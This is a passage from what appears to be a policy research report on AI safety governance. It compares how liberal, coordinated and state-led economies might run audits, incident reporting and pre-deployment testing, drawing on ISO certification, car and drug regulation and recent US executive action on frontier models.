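A few authors have applied theories of capitalism to AI, and most of them compare documents. Tonev (2024), in *From Models of Capitalism to Models of Regulation*, compared American and Chinese rules on generative AI, excluding military and security matters. China had moved earlier to binding national rules, while the United States relied more on voluntary commitments. Tonev links this difference to the countries' types of capitalism, "liberal" in the United States and "state-permeated" in China, but two countries are too few to isolate the effect of type. Tonev also reports that China's 2021 ethical norms for AI set no penalties and no means of enforcement, so some rules are largely voluntary even in a state-led economy.

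Boddum (2024), in the Danish master's thesis *Regulering af kunstig intelligens i EU, USA og Kina*, added the European Union as a coordinated economy and used one main document for each case: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's 24 guidelines of the same year. Boddum concluded that each document reflected the type of capitalism in the economy that produced it. However, the EU mixes types of economy, and President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, about 15 months after it was issued. Boddum says a comparison of Britain and the United States would be interesting, but leaves it out for reasons of scope. That comparison would have been a better test, because a theory based on types of capitalism should predict that two liberal economies will regulate AI in similar ways.

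The liberal and coordinated types fit larger samples less well. Kumar et al. coded 24 policy documents from 2018 to 2025 and attributed the differences to long-standing political and economic institutions. But one of their five models includes both Japan, usually classed as coordinated, and Australia, classed as liberal. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the national AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes and found four clusters. They concluded that countries do not follow an American, European or Chinese model.

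Four of the six English-speaking liberal economies (the United States, Britain, Ireland and Australia) fall in the same one of Antoine and Chalmers's clusters, though they share it with Sweden, Brazil and Bangladesh. The coordinated economies are spread over all four clusters. Germany is with Canada and Saudi Arabia, Japan is with China, Sweden is with the United States, and Finland is in a small group whose strategies contain little on any theme. Antoine and Chalmers add that a country's position depends on which document one picks. They used America's 2025 Action Plan, and a shorter text from March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere.

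Chauhan and Perera (2024), in *Artificial intelligence*, call on political scientists to study how the preferences of workers and companies combine under different institutions to produce AI rules. Jacobides, Gawer and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy and Geopolitics of AI Regulation*, make the general case that these rules reflect both domestic political economy and geopolitics.

These studies give some support to the idea that the American and Chinese governments write different kinds of rules, but very little to the idea that coordinated economies have their own style. Because the studies examine rules and strategies, they measure adoption at most and do not show whether anyone tests a model, reports a near miss or acts on an audit.

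### When a rule changes in transit

A copied rule can also become a different rule as courts and companies keep reacting to each other's responses. Teubner therefore calls it an "irritant" and objects to the usual term, "legal transplant", because that term suggests the rule stays the same whether its new legal system accepts or rejects it.

Teubner's example is the duty of good faith in contracts. German courts had used it for decades to require business partners to share information, cooperate and renegotiate when circumstances change. These duties suit companies with long-term relationships. British companies had fewer such relationships, so Teubner expected them to ignore a duty to cooperate. Teubner thought that if good faith had any effect in Britain, it would limit how powerful companies treat weaker parties.

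In a 1983 British case, a seed company had sold defective seed to a farmer under a contract that limited its liability. Sellers throughout the trade had used similar limits for years, and the court counted this uniformity against the clause. According to Teubner, German courts treat standard terms the same way whether one company or a whole association wrote them. An AI safety standard written jointly by the leading developers might therefore protect a company in a German court but look suspicious in a British one.

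Teubner's forecast has held up reasonably well. *On a Clear Day, You Can See the Continent* (van Dunné, 2015) describes two High Court decisions that gave good faith a larger role in English contract law, one of which the Court of Appeal overturned in 2013. English law had neither absorbed nor rejected the principle. However, the forecast was so loose that it is hard to say what result would have counted against it.

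### One audit clause in three economies

Suppose a liberal, a coordinated and a state-led economy each pass the same law. The law requires every frontier developer to have an independent auditor check once a year whether it follows its safety policy, and to correct any failure. In each country, the auditors find that 31 of Calder's 200 sampled alerts went unread for longer than the one day its policy allows. The definitions of the three types of economy determine what happens next, so the example can illustrate the fit argument but cannot test it.

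The Illinois audit law comes close to this. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that it also requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) says that it passed with broad support, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) says that legislators modelled it on bills in California and New York. A liberal economy can at least adopt such requirements quickly.

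In the liberal country, Calder chooses its auditor and pays the fee. Competitors for the work might include the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which had staff who contributed to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Calder's board reads the full report. Insurers and large customers have some reason to ask for it, but they read only what Calder chooses to show them. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that companies see AI as a business risk but lack the tools to deal with it, and that insurance, auditing and purchasing rules could help. After the bad finding, the insurer may raise Calder's premium, and Calder's lawyers will worry about the report turning up in a lawsuit. Their easiest solution is to rewrite the policy so that it promises to read alerts "promptly". Calder then passes the next audit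 without anyone reading the alerts any sooner.

In the coordinated country, an established inspection body audits Calder against an industry standard, which trade associations negotiated with the government, with some influence from consumer groups. Calder pays a fee similar to everyone else's. The inspectors and perhaps Calder's works council see the findings, but the public sees very little. The inspectors set a deadline and threaten to withhold the certificate, which Calder needs because laws and contracts refer to the standard. Calder cannot weaken the one-day limit by itself. However, this arrangement depends on an industry with enough companies to form an association, and no coordinated economy has many frontier developers. An association made up mostly of companies that *use* AI may write a standard that suits its members and neglects the most dangerous abilities.

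In the state-led country, a ministry names the approved auditors, most of them institutes with state ties. Calder cannot choose its auditor, so it hardly matters who pays. Several groups of officials may read the report. Tonev notes that nine Chinese agencies jointly issued guidance on algorithms in 2021 and expected provincial offices and Party propaganda departments to take part. After the bad finding, the ministry can stop Calder's next release within days, which no insurer or association could do. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) similarly contrasts the limited influence that governments have over industry in democratic market economies with the position in China. But the finding may also end in a quiet bargain with local officials. China's 2023 rules for generative AI also call on companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values", so auditors might spend most of their time on the model's political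 output and little on unread alerts.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

The table applies the fit argument to each practice in each type of economy. No published source makes these nine predictions. Those marked "Derived" rest only on the four steps and the definitions of the types. Where the last column names a work or an author, that work supports the mechanism, but the application to AI safety practices is still an inference.

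The predictions are about what companies do and keep doing, so a new law would not confirm any of them. They should apply most clearly after several years without a major scandal, when only the ordinary supports remain. The starting point for testing is already visible in the United States, where CEPA's *How — and who — should govern AI?* describes a presidential order that is mostly voluntary but could lead to more government review of models.

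The contrast between liberal and state-led economies rests mostly on the United States and China, so comparing countries of the same type will help more. If Britain and the United States, both liberal economies, end up with very different reporting systems, the type of economy is probably the wrong explanation, even if each country's institutions matter.

| Practice and economy | Prediction | What would count against it | Basis |
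|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation, liberal | Outside testing rests on agreements with a few developers and shrinks when political attention or commercial interest fades | Developers give testers the same access for years with no legal duty and no scandal | Derived |
| Pre-deployment evaluation, coordinated | Shared test methods arrive late, but companies then use them consistently | Companies keep their own tests, or drop the shared ones when these delay a product | Derived |
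| Pre-deployment evaluation, state-led | Almost every model passes an official test, but officials are more lenient with favoured companies | Officials delay or block favoured companies' models as often as others | *Regulatory Markets* on state influence; leniency derived |
| Incident reporting, liberal | Companies file the reports the law requires, in careful legal language, and keep near misses to themselves | Many frank near-miss reports reach an outside body without legal protection for those who file them | Kagan on litigation |
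| Incident reporting, coordinated | Companies share near misses through an association, and the public hears little | Rivals refuse to share, even where a trusted association exists | Hall and Soskice on associations as intermediaries |
| Incident reporting, state-led | Companies quickly report the incidents that officials care about, and hide those that would embarrass local officials | Authorities regularly publish reports that embarrass officials or favoured companies | Derived |
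| Third-party audit, liberal | Audits stay thorough only where insurers, customers or courts use the results | Audits stay thorough for years although none of these uses them | *AI Governance through Markets* on insurance and purchasing |
| Third-party audit, coordinated | Established inspection bodies certify companies against a negotiated standard | Companies fail to agree on a standard, or choose private auditors who work without one | Teubner on how associations set standards |
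| Third-party audit, state-led | Audit becomes a form of state inspection, and independent auditors lose business | Auditors without state ties report serious failures and keep their clients | Derived |

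## How quality and environmental certification spread between countries

ISO 9000 is a family of standards for how a company manages the quality of its work, and ISO 14001 is a similar standard for how it manages its effects on the environment. Both come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a Geneva body whose members are national standards institutes. Companies choose whether to seek certification, and outside auditors check those that do. ISO publishes yearly counts of certificates for well over a hundred countries. Few other forms of third-party audit have records covering so many years and countries, so these two standards are a good place to start testing the fit argument.

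### How a company gets certified

Suppose Weller, the invented machine-maker, wants an ISO 9000 certificate. It first writes a quality manual, which sets out its policy and the purpose, scope and procedure of each activity the standard covers, such as reviewing contracts, controlling designs, buying parts and inspecting finished machines. Then it hires a certification body, known in the trade as a registrar. Registrars include private testing companies, accounting firms, government laboratories and trade associations. An accrediting agency in each country, usually the national standards body, decides who may act as a registrar.

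The registrar's auditors read the manual and visit the factory to see whether people work the way it describes. If they do, Weller receives a certificate, typically for three years, and the auditors return periodically to check again. The certificate covers only Weller's procedures, not its machines. Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002), in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, estimate that the whole process takes nine months to more than two years. The average cost in 1996 was about $187,000, though some companies paid several million.

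Researchers disagree about whether certification is worth the money. Guler and colleagues cite one study that links it to better supplier relations and overall quality, and others that find no gain in customer satisfaction or operating performance. *Uneven geographies of organizational practice* (Neumayer and Perkins, 2004) reports surveys in which certified companies often gained more internally than from their customers, even though certification is meant mainly to reassure customers. Because the benefits are doubtful, other pressures have more influence on which companies get certified. If the benefits were large and obvious, companies everywhere would probably have signed up, and national differences would mostly reflect how quickly companies learned about certification.

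### Britain's head start

The British Standards Institution published its quality management standard, the forerunner of ISO 9000, in 1979. British companies held about 6,000 certificates under it when the first ISO 9000 certificates appeared in 1987. *A Standard Fit for Neo-Liberalism*, a Danish Institute for International Studies summary of research by Peter Gibbon and Lasse Folke Henriksen, describes the promotion of such standards in 1980s Britain as a political initiative whose aims included reforming the welfare state. Management standards gave ministers a way to steer organisations from a distance. The European Community then built ISO 9000 into its preparations for the single market of 1992.

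In September 1993 Britain held 28,096 of the world's 46,571 certificates, or 60 per cent. By December 1998 it held 58,963 of 271,847, or 22 per cent. Britain's own count had doubled, but its share fell because the number of certificates in other countries grew much faster.

| Country | Usual type | Sept. 1993 | Dec. 1998 | Growth | Per million people, 1998 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Liberal | 28,096 | 58,963 | 2.1 times | 1,000 |
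| Australia | Liberal | 2,695 | 14,170 | 5.3 times | 760 |
| United States | Liberal | 2,059 | 24,987 | 12 times | 90 |
| Switzerland | Coordinated | 569 | 6,426 | 11 times | 900 |
| Germany | Coordinated | 1,534 | 24,055 | 16 times | 290 |
| Japan | Coordinated | 434 | 8,613 | 20 times | 70 |
| China | State-led | 35 | 8,245 | 236 times | 7 |
| World | | 46,571 | 271,847 | 5.8 times | 45 |

Growth multiples can be misleadingly high for countries that started late. China's count rose 236-fold mainly because it began at 35. The world total excluding Britain grew about 11.5-fold, so growth was close to average in the United States and somewhat above average in Germany. The United States and Germany added almost the same number of certificates (22,928 and 22,521), although the United States had more than three times as many people.

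Certificates per head are a fairer comparison, and they don't correspond to the type of economy. Britain had about 11 times as many per head as the United States, though both are liberal, and Switzerland had about 13 times as many as Japan, though both are coordinated. Adding Canada (about 250 per million), New Zealand (680), the Netherlands (670) and Sweden (390) doesn't change this result. China was far behind in 1998, as one would expect of a much poorer country, but it quickly caught up in total certificates. Neumayer and Perkins report that it had more than 57,000 at the end of 2001, second only to Britain's 66,000, so its state-led economy was no obstacle to getting certificates.

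### Three pressures to copy

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. Under coercive pressure, an organisation adopts a practice because someone it depends on insists. Under normative pressure, it adopts the practice because its engineers or managers were trained to see it as the proper way to work. Under mimetic pressure, it copies organisations that seem successful because it is unsure what works.

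Requirements from governments and buyers, professional contacts, and competition all plausibly helped ISO 9000 spread. European directives required certified quality systems for some products, and government agencies in many countries began to demand certificates from their contractors. In the United States, the Department of Defense and NASA were among the agencies that decided to accept ISO certification for their suppliers. Large private buyers also demanded certification. In a 1991 survey of large firms in five European countries, including Germany, more than half required certified supplies. Engineers and production managers carried the standard from one manufacturer to another, and exporters had reason to copy rivals who might otherwise take their customers.

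According to the fit argument, a practice lasts where national institutions supply what it needs, but foreign customers can supply it too. If a bank in Frankfurt refuses to buy from uncertified AI developers, Calder has a reason to pay for audits even if nobody in its own country cares about them. With enough foreign buyers like this, the type of economy at home could have almost no effect on whether a company gets certified.

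### Trade, investment and government spending in 85 countries

Guler and colleagues tried to measure these pressures in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. Some countries lacked data for some years, which left 468 country-years. They used negative binomial regression because certificate counts, which ranged from 0 to 58,963, varied too widely for simpler models. They measured each possible cause a year before the certificates, to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect for a cause.

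Two of their measures stand for powerful customers: government consumption and the stock of inward foreign investment, each relative to the size of the economy. A third, the number of technical publications on subjects such as manufacturing and quality relative to population, stands for professional knowledge. The other two concern trade. The measure of trade ties captures how closely a country trades with others that already have many certificates:

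trade ties = sum over all partners of (partner's certificates last year) × (share of trade with that partner)²

Squaring the trade share makes a country's main partners count for much more than its minor ones. Suppose an invented country, Norland, does half its trade with Britain, 30 per cent with Germany and 20 per cent with the United States. With the 1993 counts, Britain contributes 28,096 × 0.25, or 7,024. Germany contributes 1,534 × 0.09, or 138, and the United States 2,059 × 0.04, or 82. The total is 7,244, nearly all of it from Britain. If Norland moved a tenth of its trade from Germany to Britain, the total would rise by 42 per cent to 10,258.

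The remaining measure, a similar trade profile, captures competition. It compares what two countries import and export across 34 industries, regardless of whom they trade with, and gives more weight to rivals with many certificates. Two countries that export car parts score as similar even if one sells to France and the other to Brazil.

The researchers took logarithms of these five measures, so each coefficient is roughly the percentage change in certificates associated with a 1 per cent change in the measure. The table shows the results of the full model, which also controls for labour force size, income per head, outward investment, the initial number of certificates and a time trend.

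| Measure | Coefficient (standard error) | Certificates after a 10 per cent rise |
|---|---|---|
| Government consumption | 0.463 (0.200) | 4.5 per cent more |
| Inward foreign investment | 0.369 (0.070) | 3.6 per cent more |
| Trade ties | 0.722 (0.067) | 7.1 per cent more |
| Similar trade profile | 0.146 (0.060) | 1.4 per cent more |
| Technical publications | 0.017 (0.014) | No clear effect |
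| EU membership | −0.049 (0.125) | Not applicable (yes or no); no clear effect |

By this estimate, Norland's shift towards Britain would be associated with roughly 29 per cent more certificates. The findings on foreign investment and trade ties are the most robust. They held up when the researchers repeated the analysis with ordinary least squares, a more familiar method that suits this kind of data less well, while the findings on government consumption and similar trade profile lost statistical significance.

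Guler and colleagues may still overstate the effect of trade. Their measure of a country's trade ties rises when certificates multiply among its trading partners, and certificates were multiplying nearly everywhere. Before adding the trade measures, they estimated that certificates grew by about 59 per cent a year from the passage of time alone, and afterwards by about 7 per cent. They conclude that year-to-year growth spread through trade networks, which is plausible, but the measures may also have absorbed some of a worldwide trend that had little to do with who traded with whom.

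The lack of an EU effect is easier to explain. Most of the early European growth came before 1993, and only Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the EU during the period, so there is very little data for estimating the effect of joining.

### Why this study cannot test the types

The model has country fixed effects, so each country gets its own baseline and the estimates rely on changes within a country over time. Guler and colleagues included them to remove lasting national differences they had not measured, such as state administrative structures. Germany's industry associations, patient investors and liability law barely changed between 1993 and 1998, so any effect they had on the number of German certificates is part of Germany's baseline. The results would therefore look much the same whether the type of economy mattered a great deal or not at all.

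Technical publications became strongly associated with certificates when the researchers switched from fixed effects to random effects, a method that also uses the differences between countries. They suspect that the fixed effects had absorbed lasting differences in technical knowledge. Fixed effects would absorb differences in the type of economy in the same way. The researchers could still have tested whether pressure from foreign customers works faster in liberal economies than in coordinated ones by letting the coefficients differ between the two groups, but they did not.

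Neumayer and Perkins extended the work to 130 countries and the years 1995 to 2001. Exports to the EU and Japan, the presence of multinationals, colonial ties to Europe and light domestic regulation were all associated with more certificates. But they left out corporate cultures and relations between business and government, because no suitable measures existed for so many countries. They suspect that ISO 9000 spreads more easily than most management practices because written rules define it and customers have unusually strong influence over who adopts it. An AI audit against a published standard would share both features, but confidential reporting of near misses would share neither, so the success of ISO 9000 is poor evidence that near-miss reporting will spread.

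Both studies count certificates, and Guler and colleagues limit their claims because some companies may have been certified without following the standard in their daily work. Their data could not show whether 8,245 Chinese certificates reflected as much change on the factory floor as the same number in Sweden.

### The same standard in French and German car factories

*Global Quality Norms within National Production Regimes* (Casper and Hancké, 1999) compares the car industries of France and Germany. Both countries had adopted ISO 9000 widely, with about 240 certificates per million people in France and 290 in Germany in 1998. In both, the standard helped carmakers and their suppliers modernise the way they worked, but left the existing distribution of authority and risk largely in place.

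French car companies were Taylorist: managers planned the work in detail and workers carried out small prescribed tasks. Carmakers directed their suppliers in much the same way. Written quality procedures suited this system well, and companies used them to update the hierarchy without loosening it. German companies fitted the same procedures into new ways of organising production that gave skilled workers more independence.

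In Germany, ISO 9000 also helped firms deal with uncertain liability. As carmakers came to rely on networks of suppliers, it became less clear who would be liable when something went wrong. Casper and Hancké describe the standard as an informal insurance clause against this risk, which protected the independence of small firms. A small supplier with a certificate could presumably show that it had followed accepted procedures, so it had less need to let the carmaker supervise its factory. This fits Jay Tate's account of German law, in which companies can roughly predict their liability when they follow a shared standard.

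*ISO 9000 in French and German car industry*, an earlier version of Hancké and Casper's work, argues that managers, workers and suppliers redefine a standard as they introduce it, and that they used this one to solve different problems in France and Germany. This is different from decoupling, because the standard changed how people worked in both countries. It is closer to what Teubner expected would happen to good faith in British contract law.

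The comparison supports the weaker form of the fit argument suggested earlier, that institutions shape the form a practice takes more than whether a country adopts it. But it covers only one industry in two countries, and France is a poor example of any type of economy, so the comparison does not contrast a liberal economy with a coordinated one.

### Small groups in Japan, Sweden and the United States

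Robert Cole, in *The Macropolitics of Organizational Change*, made that contrast for a practice with no certificate. He compared how small-group activities spread between 1960 and 1980 in Japan and Sweden, both coordinated economies, and in the liberal United States. In these activities, teams of ordinary workers solve problems on the shop floor or run part of their own work. The main form in Japan and the United States was the quality circle, in which a few workers learn simple statistics and meet regularly (about an hour a week in Japan) to work on quality problems. Swedish companies preferred semi-autonomous groups, which took over some everyday decisions about production.

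By the late 1970s about half of Japanese firms with more than 30 employees had some form of small-group activity, and 200,000 registered quality circles had 1.7 million members. Most large Swedish firms had modified autonomous groups, though few groups made all their own decisions. American companies ran scattered experiments, often in new plants without unions, and quietly ended many of them after a few years.

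Cole explains the difference partly by motive. Japanese and Swedish manufacturers were short of workers, and better-educated recruits did not want dull jobs. In 1970, annual turnover was half the workforce in some Swedish industries, including car-making. Swedish car executives found similar turnover in some American plants and were surprised that the managers there did not mind. American companies could hire from a large pool of unemployed people, and had made the jobs so simple that replacements needed little training.

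Organisational backing also mattered. Every chairman of the Japanese Union of Scientists and Engineers since 1948 had been a current or former head of Keidanren, the country's most powerful business association. This support meant the union could afford professional staff. It registered circles, ran conventions where members compared experiences, and published a cheap magazine for foremen and circle members. In Sweden, the employers' confederation adopted the idea in the mid-1960s and joined with the unions to sponsor ten pilot projects in 1969 and 1970.

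The nearest American equivalent was the International Association of Quality Circles, which two consultants founded in 1977. It had about 7,000 members by the mid-1980s, but it relied on volunteers, had repeated financial crises, and drew its board mostly from middle and lower management. The main American business associations put their effort into lobbying in Washington.

In both Japan and Sweden, associations collected the lessons and persuaded companies to try the practice. This supports the fit argument, which predicts strong associations in coordinated economies. But both countries also had a labour shortage, and for most of the period the United States had neither the shortage nor the associations, so American managers may simply have had no reason to try the practice.

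Events after 1980 give weak support to the idea that motive leads companies to adopt a practice and associations help it last, though a few years is too short to be sure. Competition from Japan gave American companies a strong motive, and a 1981 survey found that many were trying quality circles. Cole saw far less evidence that the circles had become a settled part of company life, and considerable resistance from managers at all levels.

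Coordinated economies also differed from each other. Japanese unions left work organisation to management, so employers could control how far the groups went. Swedish unions cooperated at first, but from 1971 they sought laws that would give workers power at every level of the company. Employers grew wary, and the early momentum faded. Cole says the Swedes attempted more than the Japanese but achieved less.

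In *Strategies for Learning*, Cole (1991) doubts a popular explanation, that Japanese culture is more group-minded. He cites a large survey in which Japanese employees were only slightly more likely than Americans to favour working in groups. He also points out that Japanese companies put great effort into rewarding and training individuals, while American car workers often felt that nobody noticed how well they did their jobs.

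Quality circles and near-miss reporting both depend on employees raising problems that their managers might not otherwise see. If the comparison holds, AI developers would need both a reporting form and a respected body to collect the reports and send useful lessons back to companies. A volunteer group of safety consultants without the backing of chief executives would probably do this badly.

### Environmental certification and the fear of written records

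ISO published ISO 14001 in 1996. A company that adopts it writes an environmental policy, sets targets, monitors its progress and corrects problems. The standard sets no limits on pollution beyond requiring a commitment to comply with the law. *An Institutional Perspective on the Diffusion of International Management System Standards*, by Delmas and Montes-Sancho, reports that 129,199 organisations in 140 countries held certificates by 2006. American sites accounted for only 4 per cent of these, although the United States had held about 9 per cent of ISO 9000 quality certificates in 1998.

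Kollman and Prakash (2001), in *Green by Choice?*, compared uptake of the international standard ISO 14001 in Britain, Germany and the United States. They also compared uptake of the European Union's own scheme, EMAS, which was open only to European sites. They first hypothesised that companies avoid such schemes where business and regulators are on bad terms. This explained why uptake was fairly high in Britain and low in the United States, but not why German companies signed up to both schemes in large numbers even though industry and government had fought over strict environmental laws. It also did not explain why EMAS was more popular in Germany than in Britain.

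They concluded that the kind of conflict matters, as does whether a country's environmental rules govern procedures or results. The American kind is adversarial legalism, Robert Kagan's term for policy by litigation. The German kind is what they call prescriptive interventionism, in which officials tell companies in detail what to do. The difference might affect voluntary audits because a German company that quarrels with its regulator over a strict rule has less reason than an American one to fear that its audit papers will end up in a lawsuit.

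This result fits poorly with the types of economy, because the two liberal countries diverged and Germany ended up closer to Britain than the United States did. How regulators and courts treat companies predicted uptake better than how companies raise money or train staff. Holger Meyer's (2012) dissertation, which examined the environmental efforts of 54 of the world's largest companies in 21 rich economies, gives the types more support. Meyer argues that national institutions are a central and neglected influence on how companies respond to public demands. But the sample has fewer than three companies per country, so one company's habits could easily be mistaken for a national trait.

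ISO 14001 requires a company to look for places where it may be breaking the law, which leaves a written record of possible violations. A survey cited by Delmas and Montes-Sancho gives direct evidence that American companies worried about these records. It was sent to 200 American firms that had earned certificates before 1999. Uncertainty about how regulators might use audit information was an obstacle for 62 per cent, and possible legal penalties for disclosures were an obstacle for 60 per cent. These firms had certified anyway, so the survey probably understates the worry among those that did not. American law journals also published many articles on the risks of certification.

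Delmas and Montes-Sancho then tested whether lawyers slowed adoption of the standard elsewhere, using data on 139 countries from 1996 to 2006. They report no country fixed effects, so lasting national traits can influence their results. From 1996 to 2000, countries with more environmental law firms per head had fewer certificates, other things being equal (a coefficient of −0.04, with a standard error of 0.02). From 2001 to 2006 the effect disappeared. They counted law firms using an American directory, which may miss firms in other countries, but the results did not depend on including the United States.

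Government commitment to the environment mattered in the earlier period and then faded, though the measure of it is rough and mixes treaty ratifications with general quality of government. Competition from similar exporters and having neighbours with many certificates became more important, while trade ties mattered throughout. This suggests that national institutions have the most influence while a practice is new and its value uncertain, and that foreign customers and competitors become the main influence once it is common. If AI audits follow the same path, differences between countries should be largest in the first few years.

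Delmas and Montes-Sancho had expected lawyers' resistance to weaken if certified companies did not end up in court. That is a plausible explanation of what happened, but they did not test it, and American uptake was still low in 2006. The same worry about lawsuits is likely to arise over AI audits, as it did for Calder's lawyers. The Illinois law makes the audit compulsory, so the worry cannot deter developers from having one, but it can still affect how much they write down before the auditors arrive.

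## Pre-deployment evaluation

Governments that are concerned with a product itself, not only with how its maker works, must decide who tests it before sale and who can stop the sale. They have mostly chosen one of three arrangements.

Under *state approval*, a company cannot sell a product until a public authority has reviewed the evidence and approved the sale. The company usually runs or pays for the tests. Under *self-certification*, the company tests the product, declares that it meets the legal standards and starts selling. The authority checks some products afterwards and can order the company to fix them. Under *voluntary testing by a public body*, the company lets government experts examine the product, but no law requires this and the experts cannot stop the sale.

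The choice between state approval, self-certification and voluntary testing matters most when the evidence about a system's safety is unclear. Under state approval, the company must wait to deploy the system until someone resolves the doubt. Under self-certification, the company can deploy it in the meantime, which exposes the public to any risk. Under voluntary testing, the company decides how to respond to the doubt.

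Car regulation fits the definitions of the types at first sight, but drug regulation does not. The definitions might suggest that liberal economies prefer self-certification backed by lawsuits, and that coordinated economies prefer approval through established inspection bodies.

### Cars

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, a year after the lawyer Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting known dangers. Federal officials write safety standards for parts such as brakes and seat belts. Carmakers test their own cars and attach a permanent label to each one certifying that it complies before they ship it. The regulator, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, buys some cars from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall.

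In Germany, a carmaker first gives the approval authority a representative car and its technical documents. A recognised testing company, such as a TÜV firm, runs or watches the tests. If the authority approves the type, the carmaker can build any number of those cars, but it must issue a certificate with each one and accept factory checks. An approval from one EU country is valid in all the others.

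The pattern does not hold in every country. Britain, a liberal economy, uses type approval for cars and kept it after leaving the EU. Canada, also liberal, relies on self-certification, as the United States does. South Korea replaced state approval with self-certification in 2003, after a 1998 trade agreement with the United States. Neighbours and export markets seem to explain these choices at least as well as the type of economy does, much as trade ties did for the adoption of ISO 9000.

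The United States uses different approaches even within a single car. A company certifies its own brakes but must get a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for the car's emissions before it can sell the car. Courts have also shaped the American system, an influence the types leave out. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst traced how the safety regulator put more of its effort into recalls after losing important cases over its standards.

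In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions only while the test lasted. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. European authorities had approved these cars and the EPA had certified the American ones, but neither check stopped Volkswagen. Researchers noticed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The EU then gave the European Commission power to test cars already on the market and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car, so European regulators now rely more on checks after sale than they used to.

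Japan's approval system had a similar failure. In December 2023, investigators reported that the carmaker Daihatsu had cheated or cut corners in safety tests on dozens of models. Daihatsu had all the required approvals, but some were based on unreliable tests. This is an example of decoupling in a coordinated economy with a strict ministry.

### Drugs

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. Until 1962, a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. The 1962 amendments, which followed the thalidomide disaster, required the FDA's explicit approval and "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that the drug worked. This is among the strictest forms of state approval, and the United States adopted it even though it has the most market-based score on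 Hall and Gingerich's index.

West Germany moved later, although thalidomide was a German drug. The company Grünenthal sold it there from 1957 to 1961, and the drug injured thousands of children. The first federal drug law, passed in 1961, only required companies to register their products. A 1976 law, in force from 1978, required approval based on evidence of quality, safety and effectiveness.

Arthur Daemmrich's *Pharmacopolitics* (2004) finds that associations in Germany did much of the work that the FDA did in the United States. German doctors' organisations and the industry association helped set the terms for testing drugs and monitoring their effects. The 1976 law kept a role for them by having professional and industry bodies nominate candidates for the expert commissions that advised the authority. Herbal and homeopathic medicines had their own commissions. In the United States,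 companies dealt publicly with a single agency, which Congress and patients' groups pressed from different sides.

In 1963 the British government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs, which had no legal powers. The industry's associations promised that their members would not market a new drug without the committee's clearance, and the arrangement lasted until a licensing law replaced it in 1971. It is probably the closest precedent for the AI Security Institute. It worked for about seven years in a liberal economy, but it had two advantages that the institute lacks. An association could make promises for nearly the whole industry, and companies knew that a law was coming. Frontier developers have never collectively promised not to release a model without a government body's clearance.

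### Opposite choices in one country

The United States lets carmakers certify the crash safety of their own cars but does not let drug companies certify the safety or effectiveness of their drugs. For a time, West Germany did almost the reverse. Its authorities approved car types under rules from the 1930s, but until 1978 drug companies only had to register their drugs. A single label for either country's economy therefore cannot predict how it regulates both cars and drugs.

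The products themselves explain some of this. A regulator can check a carmaker's claims after the sale by buying a car and crashing it, and an owner can bring back a defective one. Patients cannot judge whether a drug works, and they cannot return it once they have taken it. The timing of scandals also matters, as does whether a competent agency already exists. The FDA had decades of experience by 1962, while the federal government had no car safety agency before the 1966 act.

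The type of economy was better at predicting *who* takes part. German associations had a role in drug control that no American association had, and private inspection companies had a role in German car approval. This supports a modest version of the fit argument, in which national institutions influence who does the checking, but the hazard has more influence on whether state approval is required.

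By this reasoning, an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers is a bit like a car, because the developer can change or withdraw it, while a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, is more like a swallowed drug. Testing before release should therefore matter more for open models, which most leading Chinese developers publish.

### The American order and how it has worked

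Until mid-2026 the federal government tested frontier models only by agreement, through the institute at NIST. President Trump changed this on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which are organisations selected for early access.

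The 30 days were a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

Trump also specified that the order should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. He may have had little choice. A Lawfare podcast with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make testing compulsory. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that limits on releasing open models would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. If they are right, requiring FDA-style approval for open models would face a constitutional obstacle that the FDA itself has not faced.

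Testing by a public body is voluntary on paper in the United States, but developers seem to have had less choice in practice. Later in June the government ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5, its latest model, over security fears. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises officials for acting behind closed doors and on criteria the public had never seen. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the federal government had vetted. OpenAI added that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

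Critics from different political camps argue that the programme is mandatory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto preapproval regime within weeks of the order, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called it voluntary in name only. They have a good case, but two interventions in one month are limited evidence, and officials may have been reacting to particular models rather than following a settled practice.

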